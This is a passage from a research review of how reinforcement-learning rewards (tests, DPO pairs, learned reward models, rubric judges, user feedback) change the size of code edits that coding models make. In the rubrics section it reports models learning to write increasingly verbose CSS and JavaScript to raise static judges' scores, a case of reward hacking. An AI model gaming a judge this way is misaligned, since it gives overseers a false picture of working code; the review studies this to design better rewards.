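The starting model's editing habits also matter, but they can preserve bloat as easily as prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model helps if that model wrote small patches. Before RL, Zhan and colleagues' smallest model changed an average of 15.3 lines on one-line bugs. Some researchers argue that RL mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. If so, the trained model would keep many of its original editing habits. But during Cursor's training, both the average result and the best of several attempts improved, which suggests that RL can also lead a model to new solutions. Those solutions may come with new editing habits, and a test reward doesn't determine what those habits will be.

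### GRPO's own length effect

GRPO can change the length of a response even when the reward is a plain pass or fail. The effect comes from how the algorithm spreads an attempt's score over its tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). The original version averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses. Leaving aside some details that limit the size of each update, a token in response *i* gets the weight

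$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

where |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of tokens in the response. If a correct answer is short, each of its tokens gets a large push upward, so training favours brevity among correct answers. A long incorrect answer spreads its penalty thinly, so each token gets only a small push downward. Compared with a short failure, the long one becomes more likely.

The correction replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate, and also removes the division by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO done right". For two passes and two failures with a 4,000-token maximum, the weights are:

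| Response | Tokens | GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pass | 500 | +0.0020 | +0.000125 |
| Long pass | 2,000 | +0.0005 | +0.000125 |
| Short failure | 500 | −0.0020 | −0.000125 |
| Long failure | 2,000 | −0.0005 | −0.000125 |

GRPO weights each token of a short response four times as heavily as each token of a long one, while Dr. GRPO weights them equally. Dr. GRPO's corrected weights are also smaller overall, but developers can offset that with a larger step size.

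The two halves of the bias push average length in opposite directions, and the formula alone doesn't show which has the larger effect. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Responses got longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer even when the reward was rising more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth and made incorrect answers substantially shorter on the test questions. At least part of the growth that people had taken for deeper reasoning therefore came from the averaging. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, whose incorrect responses tended to be longer than its correct ones under GRPO's averaging.

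Other algorithms can have the same problem. The formula for PPO, an older RL method, doesn't divide by response length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they examined did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Whether current recipes use the correction

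Training methods differ on whether to divide by length. Cursor removed the division from Composer 2's training because of the bias, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that omit it. But the formulas for two large open models still include it. For one of them, GLM-5, the formula covers a reasoning stage that includes competitive programming and scientific coding.

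| Recipe | Divides by response length | Divides by standard deviation | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | yes | yes | yes |
| Dr. GRPO | no | no | no |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | yes | no | yes |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | yes | yes | no |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | no | no | yes |

Several recent papers on training agents defend averaging within each attempt, because long attempts dominate the update if every token counts equally. For example, if a batch has two passes of 500 tokens each and two failures of 4,500 each, averaging over all 10,000 tokens gives the failures 90% of the weight, while averaging within each attempt first gives them 50%. Agents make this imbalance worse because, as *EviRover* (2026) notes, repeated searches and failed steps lengthen an attempt. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) keeps the average within each attempt. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) also prefers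 it in practice. It calls averaging over all tokens sound in theory, but found that batches with many long failures could make training unstable.

None of this refutes Liu and colleagues. *ARLArena* (2026), which compares the averaging schemes for agents, repeats their point that dividing by length favours short correct attempts and penalises long incorrect ones less. Developers who keep the division seem to accept that bias in exchange for steadier training.

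Dividing by length can also make a model less successful. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example with three outcomes: a 100-step failure with probability 0.1, a one-step success with probability 0.1 and a 100-step success with probability 0.8. The expected update makes the short success more likely, partly at the expense of the long one, and the overall chance of failure rises. The example is extreme, since at these probabilities failure becomes more likely only if the long success takes more than about 33 times as many steps as the short one.

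### From long reasoning to long code

All these versions of GRPO count the whole response, which in a reasoning model is usually mostly reasoning. If an agent writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and commands before changing any code, a one-line patch brings the total to about 20,010 tokens and a 60-line patch to about 20,600. Dividing by length gives each token in the response with the smaller patch only 3% more weight. With equal patches, 5,000 more tokens of reasoning in one attempt would make a difference of about 25%. GRPO's length effect therefore acts on code only weakly, and among passing attempts it slightly favours the smaller patch.

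RL seems to make coding agents wordier overall. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) reports that GRPO consistently raised the share of software issues that Qwen3.5 models of several sizes resolved, but the models also used substantially more tokens. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* describes a coding model that learned to think harder and take more turns on difficult problems. When Cognition's staff used the model, they also saw it overthink and check its work excessively. Both observations concern the whole session, so they don't show that the code itself grew.

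Longer reasoning could make patches larger or smaller. A model whose reasoning covers ten unusual inputs may add ten checks, and one that tests its work repeatedly may leave test scripts in the repository. But a longer search for the fault may also find the one line that needs changing. Zhan and colleagues saw long reasoning with both large and small patches, so reasoning length doesn't by itself determine patch size.

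Kadam knows of no study that has directly measured the link between the amount of reasoning and the length of the code. Comparing long and short reasoning across different tasks would mislead, because hard tasks tend to need both more reasoning and larger patches. Researchers would have to keep the task and the model the same and vary only the amount of reasoning. Kadam describes work by Xue and colleagues that comes close. It found that on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, modest cuts to the number of reasoning steps often did not lower the success rate. Counting the lines in the resulting programs would show whether the code got shorter too.

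## What happens to edit size when models train on tests alone

Three groups of researchers have trained models to repair bugs using only a test-based reward, and measured how much code the models changed. Each group used this training as a control for a new reward of its own. Edits grew a great deal in Ke and colleagues' control runs. Zhan and colleagues found that edits became less precise, though not always bigger on new tasks. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu and colleagues report bulky edits after such training, but their model's edits may have been about as bulky before it.

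### From small repairs to rewrites

Ke and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which have roughly three and seven billion parameters. Their Python data came from 2,869 exercises on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. For each exercise, they gave the model a correct solution and told it to insert bugs that would be hard to find. They kept the four most varied of 32 versions and discarded any that still passed the tests, which left 10,242 buggy programs. The same procedure produced 11,200 buggy programs in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits.

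The models then trained with GRPO, making eight attempts at each program. The prompt described the problem, showed the buggy code and asked for a fix, but didn't ask the models to keep it small. As training went on, correctness improved and the edits grew to more than 0.6 line edits per line of code, or more than 12 in a 20-line program.

The final comparison used HumanEvalFix for Python, which has 164 short functions with bugs planted by people, and a Verilog test of 352 programs with bugs planted by models. Each model made 20 attempts per program. Ke and colleagues stripped out comments and formatting before counting edits, so extra comments can't account for any growth in edit size. In the table, a minimal fix is one that passes the tests with no more line edits than the known fix. The last column is the minimal fixes divided by the pass rate.

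| Model and language | Pass rate | Minimal fixes, as share of all attempts | Minimal fixes, as share of passing attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |

The 3B model's pass rate in Python rose by 27 percentage points, but its minimal fixes rose by less than one. That row alone might mean that the model kept its small repairs and solved the additional bugs by rewriting. The other three rows are worse, because minimal fixes became rarer, which means the models stopped making some of the small repairs they used to make.

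Even with ten attempts at a Python bug, both models were less likely to produce a minimal fix after training. The 7B model's chance of producing at least one fell from 74% to 49%. The 3B model's chance fell from 61% to 42%, even though its average had barely changed.

A single extra line disqualifies a patch under this threshold, but the decline remains under a looser one. If a fix may use up to twice as many line edits as the known fix, the share of the 7B model's passing fixes that qualify still falls from 83% to 68% in Python and from 85% to 35% in Verilog. When edits are counted in tokens instead of lines, the 7B model's minimal fixes in Verilog still fall from 43.5% of attempts to 16.3%.

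Ke and colleagues also checked edit size indirectly with a speed test. They let the model accept stretches of text copied from the buggy program, which saves time when the output mostly matches the input. After test-only training in Verilog, the model accepted 26% of the copied tokens, down from 50%, and generation slowed by 35%.

Ke and colleagues repeated the training with the same data, number of steps and settings, but added an edit-size term to the reward. The 7B model's rate of minimal fixes in Python rose to 81.6%, so neither the data nor the algorithm makes rewriting inevitable.

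After test-only training in Python, the model also rewrote code more often in Verilog, a language it hadn't trained on. Minimal fixes fell from 36.4% of attempts to 10.9%, and the pass rate fell from 57.1% to 48.8%. Rewriting may have helped on LeetCode exercises, but the model kept doing it in Verilog, where it evidently didn't help.

In one of the paper's examples, a function that rounds numbers to the nearest integer rounds halves in the wrong direction, and the fix is to swap two function calls. The model trained only on tests instead replaced the function with one about half as long. The new version no longer handled empty input and still rounded negative halves incorrectly.

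### Less precise edits, though not always larger ones

Zhan and colleagues trained newer models that reason before they answer (Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B) on 5,274 Python programs with planted one-line bugs. The models made six attempts at each program. Unlike Ke and colleagues' prompt, theirs told the model to fix only the bugs, make minimal edits and leave correct lines and comments alone. The test-based reward didn't depend on whether the model followed these instructions.

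Early in the 4B model's training, its edit size and pass rate rose, fell and rose again together. Then the pass rate levelled off, but edits kept growing in bursts, and the average edit on the training tasks went from 3.94 lines to 8.28. A change in the mix of passing and failing patches can't explain the growth while the pass rate was steady, so the patches themselves must have been getting larger.

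The results on 1,205 held-out tasks are harder to read. Recall here is the share of planted bugs that the model repaired.

| Model | Pass rate | Recall | Edited lines | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 48.5% → 60.1% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 35.8% → 30.0% |
| 9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 53.1% → 68.4% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 43.9% → 41.7% |
| 27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 74.1% → 71.0% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 49.8% → 43.2% |

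Edits grew slightly in the largest model and shrank slightly in the other two, while precision fell in all three. Zhan and colleagues don't explain the shrinkage, which seems at odds with the growth in edit size during training.

The two sets of averages aren't on the same scale. The 4B model's training curve climbs from about four lines, but the same model averaged 15.3 lines on the held-out tasks before any training. The researchers sampled answers more randomly during training (temperature 1.0, against 0.6 in the evaluation) and drew the held-out tasks from a verified subset of the pool. Neither difference obviously explains a gap that large, so it's safer to compare each average only with its own starting point.

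The rising pass rate could account for the shrinkage by itself, because it makes failing patches rarer. If those are *g* lines longer on average and neither kind of patch changes, the overall average falls by

$$g \times (\text{increase in pass rate})$$

With *g* = 8, the 4B model's edits should shrink by 0.186 × 8 ≈ 1.5 lines and the 9B model's by 0.227 × 8 ≈ 1.8 lines, which matches the declines in the table. The match could be luck, since *g* is a guess chosen to fit and the published averages don't separate passing patches from failing ones. But it shows that the averages could fall without either model learning to write more concise edits. At 27B, the pass rate hardly rose, so this effect would be small, and edits grew.

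Precision should have risen under the same assumption. An edit that repairs nothing has a precision of zero, so a model that repairs more bugs gets a higher average precision unless its successful repairs contain more unneeded lines. Dividing precision by recall roughly corrects for this. The correction would be exact if every program had one bug, but some have more. The ratio fell from 0.74 to 0.50 at 4B, from 0.83 to 0.61 at 9B and from 0.67 to 0.61 at 27B.

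Average length and average precision can fall together because different patches affect them most. A one-line repair that grows to four lines loses 75 points of precision but adds only three lines. Shrinking a failing 60-line rewrite to 50 lines removes ten lines without changing precision. A model that trims its largest failing patches and pads its small successful ones could therefore lower both averages, which is probably what happened at 4B and 9B.

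The uncorrected drops in precision are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Zhan and colleagues report the spread over repeated runs for their own method but not for test-only training. In a separate comparison of reward weights, test-only training left the 4B model with a precision of 33.4%, compared with 30.0% in the table. Given that 3.4-point difference, the 9B model's 2.2-point drop could easily be noise, though the 27B model's 6.6-point drop is harder to dismiss.

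Results on more realistic bugs are mixed. On 484 tasks with multi-line or repository-level bugs, test-only training changed precision by −2.7 points at 4B, +0.1 at 9B and −9.0 at 27B. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues, it made the 27B model's patches smaller. The model's successful patches changed an average of 62% more lines than the human fix before training and 47% more afterwards. Each average covers only the issues the model resolved, so the two sets differ a little. The share of issues it resolved also rose slightly, from 67.9% to 69.5%. The smaller patches are still the best evidence against the view that test-based rewards always enlarge patches, and they come from the largest model and the most realistic tasks in any of the three papers.

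### Repairing code that isn't broken

The change was more consistent when there was no bug to find. While the 4B model trained, Zhan and colleagues regularly gave it 200 correct programs to debug. It left 30.8% of them alone at the start and 20.5% by the end. On the larger set of 1,512 correct programs, the no-edit rate fell at every model size:

| Model | No-edit rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|
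| 4B | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| 9B | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| 27B | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

After training, the 9B model edited correct programs more often, but about 16% of those it edited failed their tests, down from about 30% before training. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward that penalizes broken code and ignores needless changes. On real repositories, however, the harm increased. When the researchers applied the correct fix before the agent started work, the untrained 27B model broke 11.0% of the repositories and the test-trained one broke 13.1%.

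The prompt deserves some of the blame, because it told the models that the correct programs contained errors. Zhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked the model to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if it found none. All the models showed more restraint, but the test-trained ones still lagged behind:

| Model | No-edit rate before training | No-edit rate after test-only training |
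|---|---|---|
| 4B | 68.3% | 51.4% |
| 9B | 71.0% | 51.5% |
| 27B | 75.5% | 67.9% |

The gap is wider at all three sizes than under the original prompt. Test-only training seems to have made the models less likely to treat code as correct, even when the prompt explicitly allows them to leave it unchanged.

The models' written reasoning offers a partial explanation. Trained and untrained models wrote that the code "looks correct" about equally often. But when the test-trained 9B model stopped reasoning before reaching its token limit, it left the code unchanged 1% of the time, compared with 18% for the untrained model. The trained model had usually stopped because it believed it had found a bug. When it ran out of tokens while still searching, it left the code unchanged 34% of the time.

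A simple explanation is that every program in the training data had a bug, so returning the code unchanged always scored zero and the models had no chance to learn that leaving code alone could be right. Adding correct programs to the data, and rewarding the models for leaving them unchanged, raised the no-edit rate above 70% in the two smaller models. It also cut the 4B model's edits on buggy programs from 13.8 lines to 3.8, even though the reward for those programs still depended only on the tests. Some of the apparent effect of the test-based reward therefore comes from using it only on broken code. Developers who build tasks from fixed GitHub issues also start from broken code, since they keep a task only if the tests fail before the fix.

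### A result without a starting point

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model that answers without a separate reasoning stage, on 4,141 Python programs. A script had planted one to ten bugs in each, for example by reversing a comparison. The model made 16 attempts per program during training. The researchers then tested it on 400 programs with 20 kinds of bug that were absent from training. They measured edits only in repairs that passed, so that a changing mix of successes and failures wouldn't distort the comparison.

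After training on correctness alone, the model passed 73.5% of the tasks, with an excess edit distance of 0.189 and an added cognitive complexity of 0.677. Those edits were large compared with the ones it made when the reward included an edit-size term, which had an excess edit distance of only 0.050. But the paper doesn't give the untrained model's score on the same tasks, so we can't tell whether the test-based reward made edits larger.

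It does give a score of 0.089 for the untrained model on a different test, in which every program has exactly one planted bug. The two tests use different programs and numbers of bugs, so comparing 0.089 with 0.189 doesn't show that training doubled the excess.

An experiment with adapters, small sets of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model frozen, gives better evidence of the untrained model's excess. With the smallest possible adapter, the model had a pass rate of 73.8%, an excess of 0.166 and an added complexity of 0.676 on the same test as the 0.189 figure. An adapter that small can't change the model much, and its training reward penalized large edits, so any effect should have been to lower the excess. The untrained model's excess was therefore probably 0.166 or somewhat higher. If so, training on correctness alone increased edit size slightly or not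 at all.

The nearly identical pass rates and complexity scores also suggest that training on correctness changed this model very little, so the result is weak evidence for or against the idea that such training bloats code.

### Which explanations fit

Random drift does not explain these results well, because the share of passing fixes that were minimal fell in all four of Ke and colleagues' runs. Between 63% and 74% of passing fixes were minimal before training, so drift towards the more common kind of patch should have raised that share. Something must have favoured larger edits.

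The idea that rewriting is easier than finding the fault fits better. Ke and colleagues' programs were short, the prompt contained the full problem description, and the bugs were meant to be hard to find. LeetCode problems also have many published solutions, which the models had probably seen in pretraining. With at most 1,024 tokens per reply, a model had little room to search for the fault, but it could solve the exercise again from the description.

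Zhan and colleagues' models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens before answering, were told not to write a new solution, and showed much smaller changes. This fits the rewriting explanation, but the two experiments also used different models, data and bugs, and Zhan and colleagues penalized drift from the starting model five times as strongly. A direct test of the explanation would compare how often rewrites and small repairs pass on Ke and colleagues' training tasks before training begins.

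On Zhan and colleagues' own tasks, smaller edits were weakly correlated with passing, which points the other way. This also counts against the argument that extra checks and fallbacks are insurance against failing tests, because if they gained more passes than they lost, larger edits would have passed more often. Zhu and colleagues' complexity scores don't support the argument either, since training on correctness left added complexity at about the same level as the smallest adapter did. In Ke and colleagues' rounding example, the rewrite even removed a check for empty input. But all these programs came with a fairly full description of what they should do, which left little for extra checks to guard against. Such checks could help more when the request is vague and the repository is large.

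The same correlation makes the growth of edits in Zhan and colleagues' training run puzzling, because rewarding passing tests should have made edits slightly smaller. The easy tasks may have stopped affecting the model's updates. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail, and 43% to 46% of groups were already like this before training. When the researchers took attempts from a later run that used their own reward and rescored them on tests alone, 65% of groups gave no signal. The updates then come from tasks where the model still sometimes fails. If rewriting code helps on those tasks, edits would grow late in training, as they did. Measuring the correlation again on the harder tasks, partway through training, would test this explanation.

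GRPO's length effect can't explain why passing patches grew, because it favours shorter ones. The effect comes from dividing by response length, which Ke and colleagues' listed settings avoid by averaging over all the tokens in a batch, though the formula in their appendix still includes the division.

### How far the results reach

The models in these experiments are all open and have three to 27 billion parameters, much smaller than commercial coding agents. Within that range, there is no sign that the problem lessens as models get larger. Ke and colleagues' 7B model lost more of its minimal fixes than their 3B model did, and the largest of Zhan and colleagues' models, at 27B, lost the most precision. But the 27B model also started with the smallest edits, and it improved on real GitHub issues.

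Most of the bugs were planted, and all the training used short, self-contained programs. That makes the smallest fix easy to define, but real bugs often have several good fixes. *BoostAPR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for program repair, found that for 41% of the correct fixes on SWE-bench, the tokens shared with the reference patch made up less than half of all the tokens in either patch. A patch that differs from the human-written one may therefore be a sensible alternative, so excess lines are a less reliable sign of waste on real issues than on planted bugs.

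The experiments also cover only repairs, not new features, where models have more room to over-engineer. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, came closer to feature work by training a seven-billion-parameter model on changes from real Rust pull requests. Their reward combined test results with a penalty for large edits, and they compared the trained model with the untrained one and with a prompt that asked for minimal changes. They didn't train a version on tests alone, so they didn't measure how a purely test-based reward affects the size of requested changes.

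## The two kinds of reward compared on the same tasks, and combined

Nobody seems to have trained one copy of a coding model on people's preferences and another on tests, and compared how much code each writes. The closest experiments are by Zhan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, who trained models with DPO on the same bugs as their test-only models. Both DPO models made smaller edits than the test-only models. But the researchers picked the winning answers by formula instead of having people choose them, and both formulas favoured careful edits.

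### DPO against test-only training

These are Zhan and colleagues' results on their 1,205 held-out tasks:

| Model and training | Edited lines | Pass rate | Edit precision | No-edit rate on correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 15.3 | 36.5% | 35.8% | 30.6% |
| 4B, test-only GRPO | 13.8 | 55.1% | 30.0% | 19.3% |
| 4B, DPO | 8.7 | 51.5% | 40.5% | 30.6% |
| 9B, untrained | 13.7 | 41.2% | 43.9% | 36.6% |
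| 9B, test-only GRPO | 11.9 | 63.9% | 41.7% | 30.7% |
| 9B, DPO | 7.3 | 56.6% | 52.1% | 41.3% |

DPO cut the average edit length by almost half at both model sizes, and its pass rate ended 4 to 7 points below GRPO's. A change in the mix of passing and failing patches can't explain the shorter edits. The 4B model's pass rate rose by 15 points under DPO, so failing patches would have to be about 44 lines longer than passing ones for that change alone to shorten the average edit by 6.6 lines.

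The rise in precision is less impressive because it partly reflects the larger number of repairs. Dividing precision by recall, as in the previous section, gives 0.74 for the untrained 4B model, 0.66 after DPO and 0.50 after GRPO. At 9B the figures are 0.83, 0.76 and 0.61. DPO's successful repairs may therefore have been slightly less precise than the untrained model's, though clearly more precise than those of the test-only GRPO model. Much of the saving in lines probably came from avoiding large rewrites that had never worked.

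Zhu and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion. On kinds of bug absent from training, their DPO model had an excess edit distance of 0.092, about half the 0.189 of the model trained on correctness alone. It also added about half as much cognitive complexity, 0.348 against 0.677, and had a higher pass rate, 78.7% against 73.5%. But it lost some general ability, as its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems unrelated to the repairs, fell from 32.6% to 28.0%.

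### What the pairs preferred

DPO needs only a winner and a loser for each prompt. If *w* is the winning answer and *l* the losing one, the quantity that training minimizes is

$$-\log \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(w)} - \log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(l)}\right]\right)$$

where π is the probability that the model writes an answer, and β again sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. With the labels swapped, the same algorithm would push the model towards the answers it now avoids.

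To build their pairs, Zhu and colleagues had the untrained model write eight repairs of each buggy program. They discarded the repairs that failed the tests and ranked the rest by edit distance from the known fix. The closest repair became the winner and the most distant one the loser. Both repairs in each pair passed the tests, so the pairs taught the model to prefer small edits and contained no information about correctness.

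That gap can lower the pass rate. In a second experiment, where every program had exactly one bug, DPO cut excess edit distance from 0.089 to 0.013, but the pass rate fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. The pass rate didn't fall in the main experiment, so the loss isn't inevitable, but nothing in these pairs would prevent it.

Zhan and colleagues used a different rule. Their untrained model wrote 16 repairs per program, and they ranked them by

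$$\text{score} = \text{pass} + \tfrac{1}{2}F_1$$

Here pass is 1 or 0, and F₁ is the harmonic mean of edit precision and recall. F₁ is high only if the repair fixes the bugs and changes little else. Pairing the first repair with the fifteenth and the second with the sixteenth gave 7,501 pairs for the 4B model and 7,062 for the 9B model.

Under this rule, a passing repair scores at least 1 and a failing one at most 0.5, so every pass ranks above every failure. A passing one-line fix scores 1.5, and a passing five-line patch with only one needed line scores about 1.17. The repair ranked fifteenth is a pass only if at least 15 of the 16 passed. In most pairs, therefore, a precise passing repair was preferred to a failing one, which probably explains why DPO raised the pass rate by about 15 points here. Precision mainly determined which passing repair was chosen as the winner.

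The preferences in this experiment are therefore test results with a bonus for precision. Labeling the comparison "DPO against GRPO" is misleading, because the two runs differ in reward as well as algorithm.

Another run from the same paper helps separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the criterion. Zhan and colleagues' own method uses RL with a reward of ⅔ pass + ⅓F₁, which is two thirds of the DPO ranking score, apart from small differences in how the method treats recall and scales the two terms. RL brought the average edit down to 3.0 lines at both model sizes, compared with 8.7 at 4B and 7.3 at 9B for DPO. The criterion mattered about twice as much as the algorithm. Under RL, adding F₁ to the test reward cut the average edit from 13.8 lines to 3.0 at 4B and from 11.9 to 3.0 at 9B. RL probably shortened edits more than DPO because DPO learned from a fixed set of repairs by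 the untrained model, while RL kept sampling new ones and could compare two passing repairs directly.

Fine-tuning the 9B model on its own best passing repairs, with no losing answers, also shrank its edits. They averaged 7.2 lines, practically the same as under DPO, though the pass rate was much lower, at 47.9%. Both methods train on repairs selected for precision, so that selection is a better explanation for the smaller edits than anything special about preference training.

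These experiments show that preference training has no built-in tendency to lengthen code. The model learns to write whatever kind of code is preferred in the training pairs. The experiments can't show what a reward model trained on human votes would do, because that depends on what people vote for and exactly what they are asked.

Zhu and colleagues collected some human votes on patches to check their edit measure. Three developers compared pairs of working repairs and chose the one that was easier to review. All three agreed in 77 of 100 pairs, and the majority nearly always chose the repair with less excess editing. A reward model trained on such votes would probably learn to favour small patches. But the developers were comparing repairs of the same short function and were asked about ease of review, whereas someone who picks the better of two chat replies may never look at the size of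 the change.

### A learned score on top of the tests

Companies don't have to choose one kind of reward. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model for coding agents and added its score to the test result. The reward model reads the agent's whole session and its final patch, then answers whether the agent resolved the request. Its score *s* is the probability it gives to "yes" as against "no", so it lies between 0 and 1. The reward for an attempt is

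$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ s & \text{if they fail} \\ s - 0.5 & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \end{cases}$$

The researchers trained the same 30-billion-parameter model with different rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, the combined reward reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. The learned score alone improved the model faster at first but did worse than the combination later, which Shum and colleagues put down to errors in a score that nothing verifies. The pattern was similar on four other benchmarks:

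| Benchmark | Tests alone | Learned score alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% |

This experiment compares a learned reward with tests, using the same base model and tasks, but the learned reward isn't based on human preferences. Shum and colleagues trained the reward model on about 100,000 sessions they had labelled by running tests, so its score predicts the test result. They also don't report patch size or code length, so the extra three points could have come with smaller patches, larger ones or no change in size.

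The formula shows where a length bias could enter. A passing attempt never scores below a failing one, so the learned score can't make the model prefer a long failure to a short success. But it alone determines how passing attempts rank against each other. Suppose four attempts all pass and their learned scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Tests alone would give no training signal. The combined rewards have a mean of 1.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the first two attempts get +1 and the other two −1, even though their scores differ by only 0.1. If the longer patches had the higher scores, training would strongly favour length on tasks the model has already mastered.

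A reward model trained on test results may still overrate long code, as the one in *CodeScaler* did. But a score that predicts passing could equally well favour short patches if they pass more often, as they did by a small margin in Zhan and colleagues' samples.

Checking a reward model before training wouldn't show whether it leads to bloated patches. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In RL, one produced steady progress, while training with the other collapsed. The one that led to collapse was worse overall at separating successes from failures, and its predicted probabilities were further from the actual success rates. If reward models with such similar selection scores can affect the pass rate so differently, their effects on patch size could differ too. Counting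 the lines in the patches each trained model writes would measure this directly.

### Rubrics and judges

Some tasks have no usable tests. A web page, for example, can run without errors and still look bad or respond wrongly to a click. For these tasks developers often use a rubric, a checklist that a language model applies to the result. *The Verification Horizon* describes rubrics for web pages that average 25.9 items. Of these items, 38% concern function, and the rest cover content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

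Rubrics mostly give credit for what is present. If adding a panel to a page has a one-in-ten chance of satisfying one more of 26 rubric items, it raises the expected score by about 0.004, and the model loses no points for the added code. Test-based rewards create the same incentive to add a fallback that might satisfy a hidden test, but a rubric has many more items to aim at. Mahmoud and colleagues reported in 2026 that rubric rewards lengthen answers too.

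The Qwen team saw this happen to code when they ran RL on web pages with three judges. Two were static and scored fixed material such as screenshots and source code. The third was interactive. A planner listed clicks, scrolls and form entries, a browser carried them out, and the judge scored recordings of what happened. Under the static judges, the model learned to raise its scores by writing increasingly verbose CSS and JavaScript (the code for a page's styling and behaviour). Output length stayed stable under the interactive judge, and the test scores ended higher.

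This is stronger evidence than the ranking errors in *CodeScaler*, because it shows what a model does after training on a judge's scores. A judge that reads code can evidently reward the appearance of having implemented something. The interactive judge solved this problem because it could see whether a feature worked, not because the code was hidden, since it also received the source code.

The experiment is limited evidence about patches. The curves show the length of the model's whole output, which for a new web page is mostly code, rather than the size of an edit. None of the three runs used tests alone. The judges were language models with checklists, and their verdicts differ from people's. The rubric scores ranked eight coding models much as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but the judge agreed with the human verdict in only 34% to 41% of individual match-ups. The low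 agreement is the more worrying result because RL learns from comparisons between individual answers.

### Users as the judges

Training can also use people's ordinary reactions to a coding assistant instead of votes on pairs of responses. *The Verification Horizon* describes feedback from senior engineers who used an assistant in their daily work. A language model labeled each reply to the assistant in 125,528 of their sessions as positive, neutral or negative (for example, "No, revert it" is negative). Excluding the opening requests, 20.0% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive.

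The Qwen team trained the coding model directly on these reactions, using a variant of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. This training makes the stretches of work that users liked more likely and those they rejected less likely. The team chose not to train a reward model because they thought it would reduce users' varied and loosely stated wishes to a crude substitute, which a stronger coding model would learn to exploit. The trained model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, against 54.2% for plain imitation of the same sessions.

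Errors in execution made up 56.6% of users' complaints and misunderstandings 21.1%, which leaves at most 22.3% for everything else, including changes nobody asked for. The team also scored the trained model's behaviour on six dimensions, of which overaction is the closest to over-editing. On tasks the model solved, every dimension improved by 0.5% to 6.8% compared with imitation. These are a judge's scores, not line counts, so they suggest at most a small gain in restraint.

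User feedback probably underweights bloat. An engineer who dislikes the size of a working patch may still accept it and move on to a new request, which the annotation rules treat as a sign of approval. Like a test, this kind of preference signal often doesn't penalize extra lines if the code works.

### The missing comparison

A proper test would start from one open model that has had no RL on code, and train several copies on the same tasks with the same algorithm, number of attempts and drift penalty. Only the source of the reward would change:

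| Copy | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests, pass or fail | The test-based reward alone |
| 2 | Reward model trained on test results | Shows the effect of using a learned score |
| 3 | Reward model trained on developers' votes | Adds the effect of human taste |
| 4 | Votes, counted only when the tests pass | The combination that companies are likely to use |

Without the second copy, a difference between the first and third would be ambiguous. If the second and third both wrote longer code than the first, the likely cause would be learned scores in general. If only the third did, the likely cause would be the developers' preferences. If all three wrote longer code than the untrained model, the cause would more likely be something they share, such as training only on broken programs.

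The votes for the third copy would have to come from developers who see answers the way users do, with a mix of working and broken code. Ideally, half of them would see the whole reply and the other half only the changed lines, and a separate reward model would be trained on each set of votes. The results from Zhu and colleagues' reviewers suggest that people who look at the changes will favour small ones. It is not known whether people who read a whole reply do the same, and if they don't, the result could reverse.

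The tasks should include bugs with a known smallest fix, programs that are already correct, and requests for new features. For each copy, researchers would count the edited lines and the length of the finished code, and measure comments and the explanation to the user separately. They would compare only patches that pass, on tasks that all the copies solve, and at points in training where the pass rates are about equal. Otherwise a copy might seem to write less code only because it had learned less.

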